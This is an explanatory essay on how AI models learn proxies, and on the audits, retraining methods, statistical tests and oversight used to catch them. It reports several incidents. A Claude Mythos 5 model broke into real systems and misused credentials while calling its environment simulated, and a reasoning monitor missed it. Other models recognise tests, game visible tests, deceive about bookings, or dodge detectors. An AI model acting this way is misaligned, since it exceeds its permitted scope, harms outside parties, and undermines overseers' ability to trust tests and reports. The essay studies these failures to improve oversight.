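| Method | What the investigator needs first | Can it reveal an unsuspected proxy? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a feature | A specific feature to test | Rarely | New inputs for every suspicion |
| Attribution map | Examples to inspect | Yes, if the cue is visible and in one place | Looking through many maps |
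| Linear probe | Labelled examples of a property | No | Reliable labels and access to activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | A prompt or an odd behaviour | Yes, if one of its features reflects the proxy | Training it and interpreting its features |
| Searching the training data | A rough idea of the topic | Yes, if the data mention it | Access to the data |
| Test conversations | A general concern | Yes, if the behaviour appears | Thousands of conversations and human review |

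None of these methods can show that a model has no further proxies. Planted behaviours at least give an estimate of how often an audit misses something. Suppose that a model has a 30 per cent chance of relying on a harmful proxy, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect the proxy 58 per cent of the time, the chance that the model has one after a clean result is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.42}{0.3\times0.42+0.7}\approx0.15$$

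If the audit would detect it only 22 per cent of the time, the chance is still 25 per cent.

The detection rate comes from proxies that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The teams in Anthropic's game could look for documents that stated all 52 errors, but developers can't expect their training data to explain what went wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief training on one behaviour changes only a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a proxy learned throughout training may leave more diffuse traces. Nobody has a complete list of the proxies in an ordinary model, so we can't measure what share of them an audit would find.

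## Can training be changed so that the proxy is not learned?

To reliably remove a proxy that an audit has found, developers have to retrain the model with information that the original objective and data lacked. More training on the same objective and data, or a different optimiser, will not reliably do this because neither adds that information. Remedies therefore differ mainly in what developers need to know to use them.

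### Rebalancing and the worst group

The proxy is easiest to avoid when developers know what it is and have labelled it in every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied this case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using a dataset they built called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with 95 per cent of the waterbirds over water and 95 per cent of the landbirds over land. Each combination of bird and background is a group. The table combines the real group sizes with invented accuracies.

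| Group | Training images | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 85% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 60% |
| Weighted average | 4,795 | 97.1% |

This model gets four in ten waterbirds on land wrong, but its average accuracy looks excellent. An engineer trying to raise the average would also have little reason to fix the problem, because gaining half a percentage point on landbirds on land would raise it slightly more than gaining 30 points on waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy, which is 60 per cent here, shows the failure.

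A simple remedy is rebalancing, in which training draws equally often from every group. Each waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

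Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses. Each training step then counts an example in proportion to its group's weight.

The researchers also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words like "never" correlate with contradiction. Each cell gives the average accuracy followed by the worst-group accuracy.

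| Dataset | Plain training | Rebalancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28. Rebalancing did nearly as well on the image data but failed on the sentence data.

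But group DRO didn't work by itself. A large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land, after which its training loss is close to zero in every group and the largest group loss, which group DRO minimises, can barely fall further. With ordinary settings, group DRO and plain training both scored 41.1 per cent in CelebA's worst group. The researchers had to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by ending training early. Doing this without group DRO wasn't enough. With a strong penalty on large parameters, plain training scored 21.3 per cent in the worst group of Waterbirds, because it lost accuracy on the rare groups first, while group DRO scored 84.6 per cent.

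The group labels don't have to be perfect. When the researchers replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct attribute and 37.8 per cent with plain training.

Leaving out a group is riskier, because group DRO can leave the omitted group worse off than plain training would, as Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They don't claim that this usually happens, and incomplete labels still helped in their experiments. On a set of online comments with labels for only one identity, such as Muslim, group DRO scored 62.9 to 66.7 per cent in the worst group across all identities, compared with 48.0 per cent for plain training.

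Mislabelled examples in a small group are another danger. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that Waterbirds contains mislabelled birds. Under rebalancing, one labelling mistake among the 56 waterbirds on land would count as much as 62 among the landbirds on land.

### Retraining only the last layer

Labelling the proxy in every training example is expensive, but a small balanced set may be enough. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first trained a network in the ordinary way. They then replaced its last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer, with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each group, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to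 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each.

To see why this can work, suppose that $h_1$ is $+1$ for the shape of a waterbird and $-1$ for the shape of a landbird, and that $h_2$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. If the last layer computes $h_1+3h_2$, a waterbird on land gets $1-3=-2$, and the network classifies it as a landbird. A new last layer that computes $3h_1+h_2$ gives the same picture $3-1=2$ and classifies it correctly. The last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, so if retraining it repairs the model, the network must have already encoded the bird's shape but given it too little weight. A linear probe works the same way, except that here the probe replaces the model's last layer.

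Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on Waterbirds scored 73.8 per cent in the worst group with the usual backgrounds and 93.7 per cent with grey ones. Even a network trained on pictures with no exceptions, so that every waterbird was over water, improved from 38.4 to 94 per cent.

These networks had already been trained on a large general collection of photographs, which may have supplied the bird features. The researchers also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those in the experiment where a network used a digit and ignored the vehicle below it. When as few as 1 per cent of the training pictures broke the link between the digit and the answer, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. When none did, it could still recover a second digit or an item of clothing,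 but it did much less well with vehicles. Simplicity bias can therefore keep a network from learning a feature properly, but often the network learns the feature and doesn't use it.

Retraining only a network's last layer has a limited effect. Image networks tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people classify them by shape. A standard network classified by shape in 21.4 per cent of pictures where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training a whole network on them raised it to 81.4 per cent.

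### Looking for what stays the same

Developers who can't label the proxy may still know which hospital or camera each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to use this information. It looks for features such that one classifier is the best possible in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(\Phi,\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\beta\in\arg\min_{b}R^e(\Phi,b)\;\text{ for every } e$$

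Here $\Phi$ turns an example into features, $\beta$ is the classifier that uses them, and $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$.

One test of invariant risk minimization (IRM) used coloured digits. The digit predicted the label 75 per cent of the time in every environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) reports that the colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment. A model trained in the ordinary way relied mainly on colour and did worse than chance in the test. IRM looks for a classifier that is the best one in both training environments. A classifier that uses colour can't meet this condition, because the odds that colour is right are 9 to 1 in the first environment and 4 to 1 in the second. The odds for the digit are 3 to 1 in both, so only a classifier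 based on the digit meets it. The model trained with IRM did worse than the ordinary model in the training environments, but it relied less on colour and did better in the test.

The condition is hard to satisfy exactly, so in practice IRM adds a penalty for violating it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that if the data combine stable and unstable features linearly, IRM finds the intended rule only when there are more environments than unstable features. With too few environments, a rule that uses only unstable features can have a lower training loss than the intended one. Collecting more examples from the same environments doesn't help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited supply.

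For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a rule can nearly satisfy the practical version of IRM but still behave like an ordinarily trained model once the environment changes enough. Training might find a better rule, but the method can't guarantee it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that the practical version can miss the stable pattern even in very simple problems, and can do worse than ordinary training.

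Large comparisons were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several environments, and found that carefully implemented plain training matched the best published results on every dataset. The paper also argued that an algorithm for new environments is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, since developers don't have data from those environments to tune it on.

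More recent results for IRM are inconsistent. When Gourabathina and colleagues labelled only the ages of patients with heart disease, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 44.8 per cent, compared with 91.1 per cent for plain training. But on chest X-rays with only race labelled, IRM scored 71.4 per cent and plain training scored 41.7 per cent.

### Methods that need no labels for the proxy

If developers don't know what the proxy is, they can try to infer it from the model's mistakes. A method called Just Train Twice trains one model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives those examples more weight when training a second model. This works to the extent that the mistakes come from the proxy failing rather than from blurred pictures or wrong labels.

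Another approach is to train the model to use a variety of features, so that it doesn't depend on whichever one it learned first. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (DPE) trains a group of classifiers that differ from one another. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead hides random parts of the input from the model's attention during training, so that the model has to use more of the input.

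Many methods that claim not to need group labels use them indirectly. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that almost all of these methods choose their settings by checking worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. Gourabathina and colleagues removed the group labels from the validation data as well. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with a last row from Kirichenko and colleagues for comparison.

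| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Online comments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% |
| DPE | 91.0% | 81.9% | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% | 77.7% |

Just Train Twice had scored 86.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 81.1 per cent on CelebA when its developers tuned it with group labels. Some of the drop may come from differences in implementation, but the method did worse than plain training on three of the four datasets. Gourabathina and colleagues developed MARLA, which corrects the last layer only in the directions where the model's errors concentrate. MARLA and DPE came close to or beat group DRO on two datasets but scored well below it on the other two.

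These are good results for methods without labels, though each method's figures come from its own developers. Waterbirds may also make the problem look easier than it is. Sagawa and colleagues split its validation pictures evenly between the two backgrounds for each kind of bird, so tuning a model on them gives the benefit of balanced data without group labels. An ordinary validation set would have the same skew as the training data.

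Someone also has to decide which classifier in a diverse group to trust. If one uses grass and another uses the cow's shape, the original data isn't enough to choose between them. The methods that Yunis tried in language modelling didn't bring a significant gain either.

Most recent work still assumes some knowledge of the proxy. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), all but one of the correction methods require group labels, and the study considers only one proxy at a time. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses Waterbirds and CelebA as benchmarks and compares methods that use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all.

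### Telling a language model who is grading it

Group labels suit tasks with a fixed set of answers. For a chat assistant, the problem is often feedback that rewards the wrong thing, and developers may have no better feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing the flaw to the model instead of removing it. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator, for example how biased or gullible it is. When people use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator. Unlike inoculation prompting, the method doesn't ask for the unwanted behaviour during training.

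In their first experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing that was always slanted, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each example with its slant. They then asked the model for unbiased writing. A second model judged whether the output treated opposing views even-handedly.

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
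| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |

The correct labels undid a little under half of the damage from the slanted data. Harris and colleagues treat this result as only a rough indication because the judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training examples.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning. A user proposed an answer to a simple addition problem, and Qwen 2.5 7B had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting one earned $s$ points, where $s$ measured how suggestible the evaluator was and varied from 0.5 to 1.5. If the values were evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer also earned 1 point on average, so a model that wasn't given $s$ would score no higher by correcting the user. The labelled model was given $s$, and after training the researchers told it that the evaluator wasn't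 suggestible at all. It accepted an average of 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for the model trained without labels. Training succeeded with six random seeds and failed with the other three. The task was also fairly easy, because rejecting wrong answers already earned more whenever $s$ was below 1, and the model only had to continue a pattern from its training.

The method assumes that developers can describe what is wrong with their feedback, that the model understands the description, and that it can work out what a better evaluator would want without having been trained by one. It therefore cannot address flaws that nobody has noticed. Even success carries a risk, because the method teaches a model to behave according to what it believes about its evaluator, which is close to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. A model trained this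 way might behave well only while it believes the description in its prompt. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that the technique could hide failures instead of removing them, and they have not yet compared it directly with inoculation prompting.

### When another proxy takes its place

Removing a proxy doesn't ensure that the model will learn the intended feature. Suppose the team with the cow detector penalises any use of grass, but fences appear in 90 per cent of the pictures with cows and 10 per cent of those without. A rule based on fences is right 90 per cent of the time, only five points below the grass rule. If the detector learned this rule, it would pass every test for reliance on grass, and the small drop in accuracy would look like an expected effect of the repair.

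Zhao and colleagues found signs of such substitution in image networks. They trained some networks on pictures with informative backgrounds, some on pictures with informative watermarks, and some on pictures with both, then tested them on pictures where these cues were misleading. The networks trained with backgrounds alone did worst, even compared with those trained with both cues. Removing only the watermarks from pictures that have both could therefore make a network rely more on the background, the more harmful cue.

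The replacement behavior may also be harder to detect. After Williams and colleagues stopped an assistant from lying about bookings, it began to talk users out of booking, which a reader could mistake for helpful advice.

Penalising a model when a detector finds the proxy creates a similar problem. If developers add a probe's reading to the loss, training can lower that reading either by making the model stop using the proxy or by changing how the model encodes it, so that the probe no longer detects it. Both reduce the penalty equally, and the second may require a smaller change to the model. Developers who train against one detector therefore need another that they keep out of training.

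## What can tests and oversight establish when the proxies are unknown?

An audit can miss a proxy, and a repair can replace one proxy with another. Developers therefore usually have to decide whether to release a model without knowing everything it relies on, and they base that decision largely on tests. A passed test is stronger evidence when it includes more trials, but where the trials came from matters even more.

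### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a model fails in a fraction $p$ of cases. The probability that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all $n$ trials, statisticians put its failure rate below $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence, because a model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3 per cent.

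For a widely used model, a bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate may not be good enough. A test of 1,000 answers has a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000, but if the model gives a million answers a day, the fault would appear about 100 times a day. The bound also requires the trials to be independent. A thousand photographs of the same 50 cows may provide little more evidence than 50 photographs would, and the bound for 50 trials is about 6 per cent.

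The bound covers only cases drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose the cow detector finds the cow in all of 1,000 meadow photographs, and a customer then uses it where one cow in ten is on a beach. The test puts no limit on failures at the beach, so the overall failure rate could be as high as

$$0.9\times0.003+0.1\times1\approx0.103$$

or about 10 per cent. If all the customer's cows are on beaches, the test is compatible with any failure rate at all. Another million meadow photographs would shrink only the first term.

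### Testing on requirements that training left out

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose testing a model on new kinds of requirements as well as new examples. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a branch of learning theory. It represents the intended task as a large collection of requirements, each with its own loss function, source of examples and threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations and another might cover stop signs. Developers train the model on some requirements and keep others for testing.

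Let $r_t(h)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ on requirement $t$, and $\tau_t$ the threshold. The model's risk over a collection $\mathcal{Q}$ of requirements is the average squared amount by which it exceeds the thresholds:

$$R(h;\mathcal{Q})=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{Q}}\bigl[\max\{0,\;r_t(h)-\tau_t\}^2\bigr]$$

Doing better than one threshold demands earns nothing, so it can't make up for missing another. The misalignment gap is the difference between the risk over all requirements, $\mathcal{T}$, and the risk over those used in training, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{tr}}$:

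$$G(h)=R(h;\mathcal{T})-R(h;\mathcal{T}_{\text{tr}})$$

A large positive gap means that the model meets the rest of the objective less well than its success in training suggests. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small.

The first validation theorem gives the amount of testing needed to estimate the gap to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, when all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. Testers draw $N$ fresh requirements and $k$ examples for each, where

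$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil,\qquad k=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

The procedure is then repeated with $N$ random draws from the training requirements. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $N$ is 3,506. With 10 examples for each fresh requirement and each training draw, the test uses 70,120 examples in all.

An error of 0.1 is large on a squared scale. Suppose developers accept an error rate of 5 per cent on every requirement, and the model meets all the training requirements but gets 35 per cent of cases wrong on every fresh one. It exceeds each fresh threshold by 0.3, which gives a gap of only 0.09 when squared, so an estimate of zero would still satisfy the guarantee. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more efficient method, in which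 ten times the precision requires about a hundred times as many examples instead of a thousand. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

A certificate that requires less testing works much like the $3/n$ rule. If a model passes 600 randomly drawn requirements with 35 examples each, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on fewer than 1 per cent of requirements. Under the $3/n$ rule, 300 requirements would be enough, but this certificate needs twice as many because 35 examples may reveal a violation of that size only about half the time.

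These guarantees depend on developers freezing the model before the test. If they use the results to improve it, they need new requirements for the next test. More importantly, the requirements have to represent what people want. If nobody who writes them thinks of beaches, none of the 3,506 requirements will mention one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest an AI agent could write requirements, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model being tested.

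### Reviewers who see answers but not reasons

People can notice faults that no written requirement covers, but they mostly see a model's outputs, not the rule that produced them. A language model's written reasoning can also mislead reviewers, even though it seems to reveal that rule.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its environment was simulated. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in July and described the incidents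 as closer to operational failures.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that changed this view. Researchers had restarted the model from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the earlier transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on with the task, and that its July report had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

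### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

Human review is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models to grade or monitor other models. This works best if the reviewer's mistakes differ from those of the model it reviews.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are, beyond the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

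$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models. Suppose each of two models gets 80 per cent of four-choice questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would give the same answer about 65 per cent of the time. If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.42.

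In one study, nine models judged written answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The researchers also controlled for accuracy, since more accurate models may both deserve higher scores and resemble a good judge, and still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 per cent, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Choosing a more capable judge may not help, because among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

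*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one public leaderboard (33 per cent if they had chosen at random) and 42 per cent on another (13 per cent at random). A model used as a judge marks another model's mistake as correct when it makes the same mistake itself, so judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

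Using several reviewers helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas people's errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

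To see what such a correlation could mean for oversight, suppose that two reviewers each miss a fraction $q$ of faults, and that their misses have a correlation of $\rho$. The probability that both miss a fault is

$$q^2+\rho\,q(1-q)$$

With $q=0.1$, the probability that both reviewers miss is 1 per cent if they are independent, 2.8 per cent if their correlation is 0.2, and 7.9 per cent if it is 0.77. At 0.77, the second reviewer catches only about a fifth of what the first one misses. These figures are only illustrative, because forecasting errors may not be correlated to the same degree as missed faults.

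Some of the agreement on exam questions has an innocent explanation, since certain wrong answers are tempting to everyone and the official answer is sometimes wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge against verified answers for each model it grades, which would measure the bias whatever its cause.

A reviewer can also err by relying on a biased account. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The company's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

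### Models that recognise a test

The $3/n$ bound also fails if a model behaves differently during tests. For a model that can recognise a test, being tested is a feature present in every trial but missing from most ordinary use, much as grass was present in nearly every cow picture.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to distinguish 413 transcripts from tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. The models may have relied partly on superficial cues, because all of them tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use.

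A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes on the activations of all six models it examined could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Experiments that change the model provide better evidence that it uses this information. In 2025, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning that it was being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made misaligned actions more likely in some scenarios designed to tempt the model. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores.

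The size of the effect is uncertain. When researchers added or removed such remarks in the reasoning of several open models, the answers changed only slightly. But a model may recognise a test without writing it down, so it may still be aware of the test when its reasoning contains no such remark or when researchers have removed one. Telling the model that it is in real use may not remove this awareness either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model whose output of a particular marker depended strongly on whether the prompt suggested a test. Stating that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

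A model that recognises a test might behave better, as one would expect if it seeks reward and its grader rewards honesty. It might also behave more recklessly if it believes its actions have no real consequences. Because either effect is possible, the Mythos 5 incident is hard to interpret and was hard to predict from tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no solution within the permitted scope.

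Anthropic has since added such an exercise. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show how often they would do the same to a real system.

### Testing and monitoring in practice

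Evaluators can make a test more informative by scoring the same work in two ways, one that is easy for a model to game and one that is harder. Suppose two coding agents each repair a program. Both can see 20 software tests while they work, and the evaluators hold back 200 more.

| | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Agent B | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

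In these invented figures, Agent A does better on the visible tests, but the large gap between its visible and hidden test scores suggests that it found ways to pass the visible tests without properly repairing the program. A small gap is weaker evidence that an agent's repair is sound, because the people who wrote the hidden tests may have overlooked the same problems that the visible tests miss. The hidden tests also have to stay out of training and model selection.

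Monitoring after release collects cases from real use, which no test can fully imitate. But it finds failures only after they happen, and can miss some. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for signs of internet access and missed one of four incidents. It then searched 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. But since a Claude model reviewed the work of other Claude models, it may have shared some of their blind spots.

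Limits on use can keep a model closer to the conditions it was tested in, even if nobody knows what it relies on. For instance, a farmer can use the cow detector only in meadows. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Outside evaluators can question assumptions that a developer's staff take for granted, but they depend on the evidence they receive. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed in the report that it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. An early version of that model had been involved in the fourth incident in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August, after it had begun assembling transcripts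 for METR's investigation of the other three. Reviewers can therefore lack relevant evidence even when no one has withheld it. The incident doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task is not a hidden goal.

### What rules and company policies require

Much of this testing depends on companies' own policies. Li and colleagues cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta as examples of how the industry uses evaluations to decide whether to release a model and to argue that it is safe. They recommend that developers also report how easily models can recognise each evaluation.

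Anthropic made voluntary commitments after the incidents. It introduced more thorough monitoring and set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. It also gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend by agreement.

Unlike voluntary policies, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it will also require human oversight and monitoring after release, but those requirements have not yet taken effect. A required test may still measure the wrong thing, which was the problem with the model that predicted health costs.

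### Can a track record replace an explanation?

One might object that users don't need to know what a model relies on if it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists still don't fully know how lithium stabilises mood. Regulators approve medicines mainly because trials show that patients do better with them. By the same argument, users have some reason to trust a model that has given good results in a million real cases, whatever rule it follows.

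This is a good argument for some systems. For example, a hospital might use an X-ray model that never changes, keep the same scanners, and see similar patients. If its doctors later confirm each diagnosis by other means, the $3/n$ bound applies directly to the failures they care about. Knowing which pixels the model uses might help them improve it, but they can estimate how often it fails without knowing this.

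The argument depends on measuring the right outcome, which medicine has sometimes failed to do. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable assumption that this would prevent deaths. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths. The researchers could detect the harm without knowing how the drugs caused it because they counted deaths instead of irregular heartbeats and compared patients who received the drugs with similar patients who didn't. The asthma model could have built up a record of accurate predictions under the usual care, but that record would lack such a comparison.

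The comparison with medicines fits general-purpose assistants less well. People keep finding new uses for assistants, while a medicine is approved for particular conditions and doses. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, whereas a pill's chemistry doesn't change in a trial. Developers update their models often, and a million successful cases with one version are weak evidence about the next unless the two behave alike in the situations that matter. Because of underspecification, similar test scores can't establish that they do. To apply the old record to a new model, developers would need evidence that it relies on the same features as the old one, but the track record was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.
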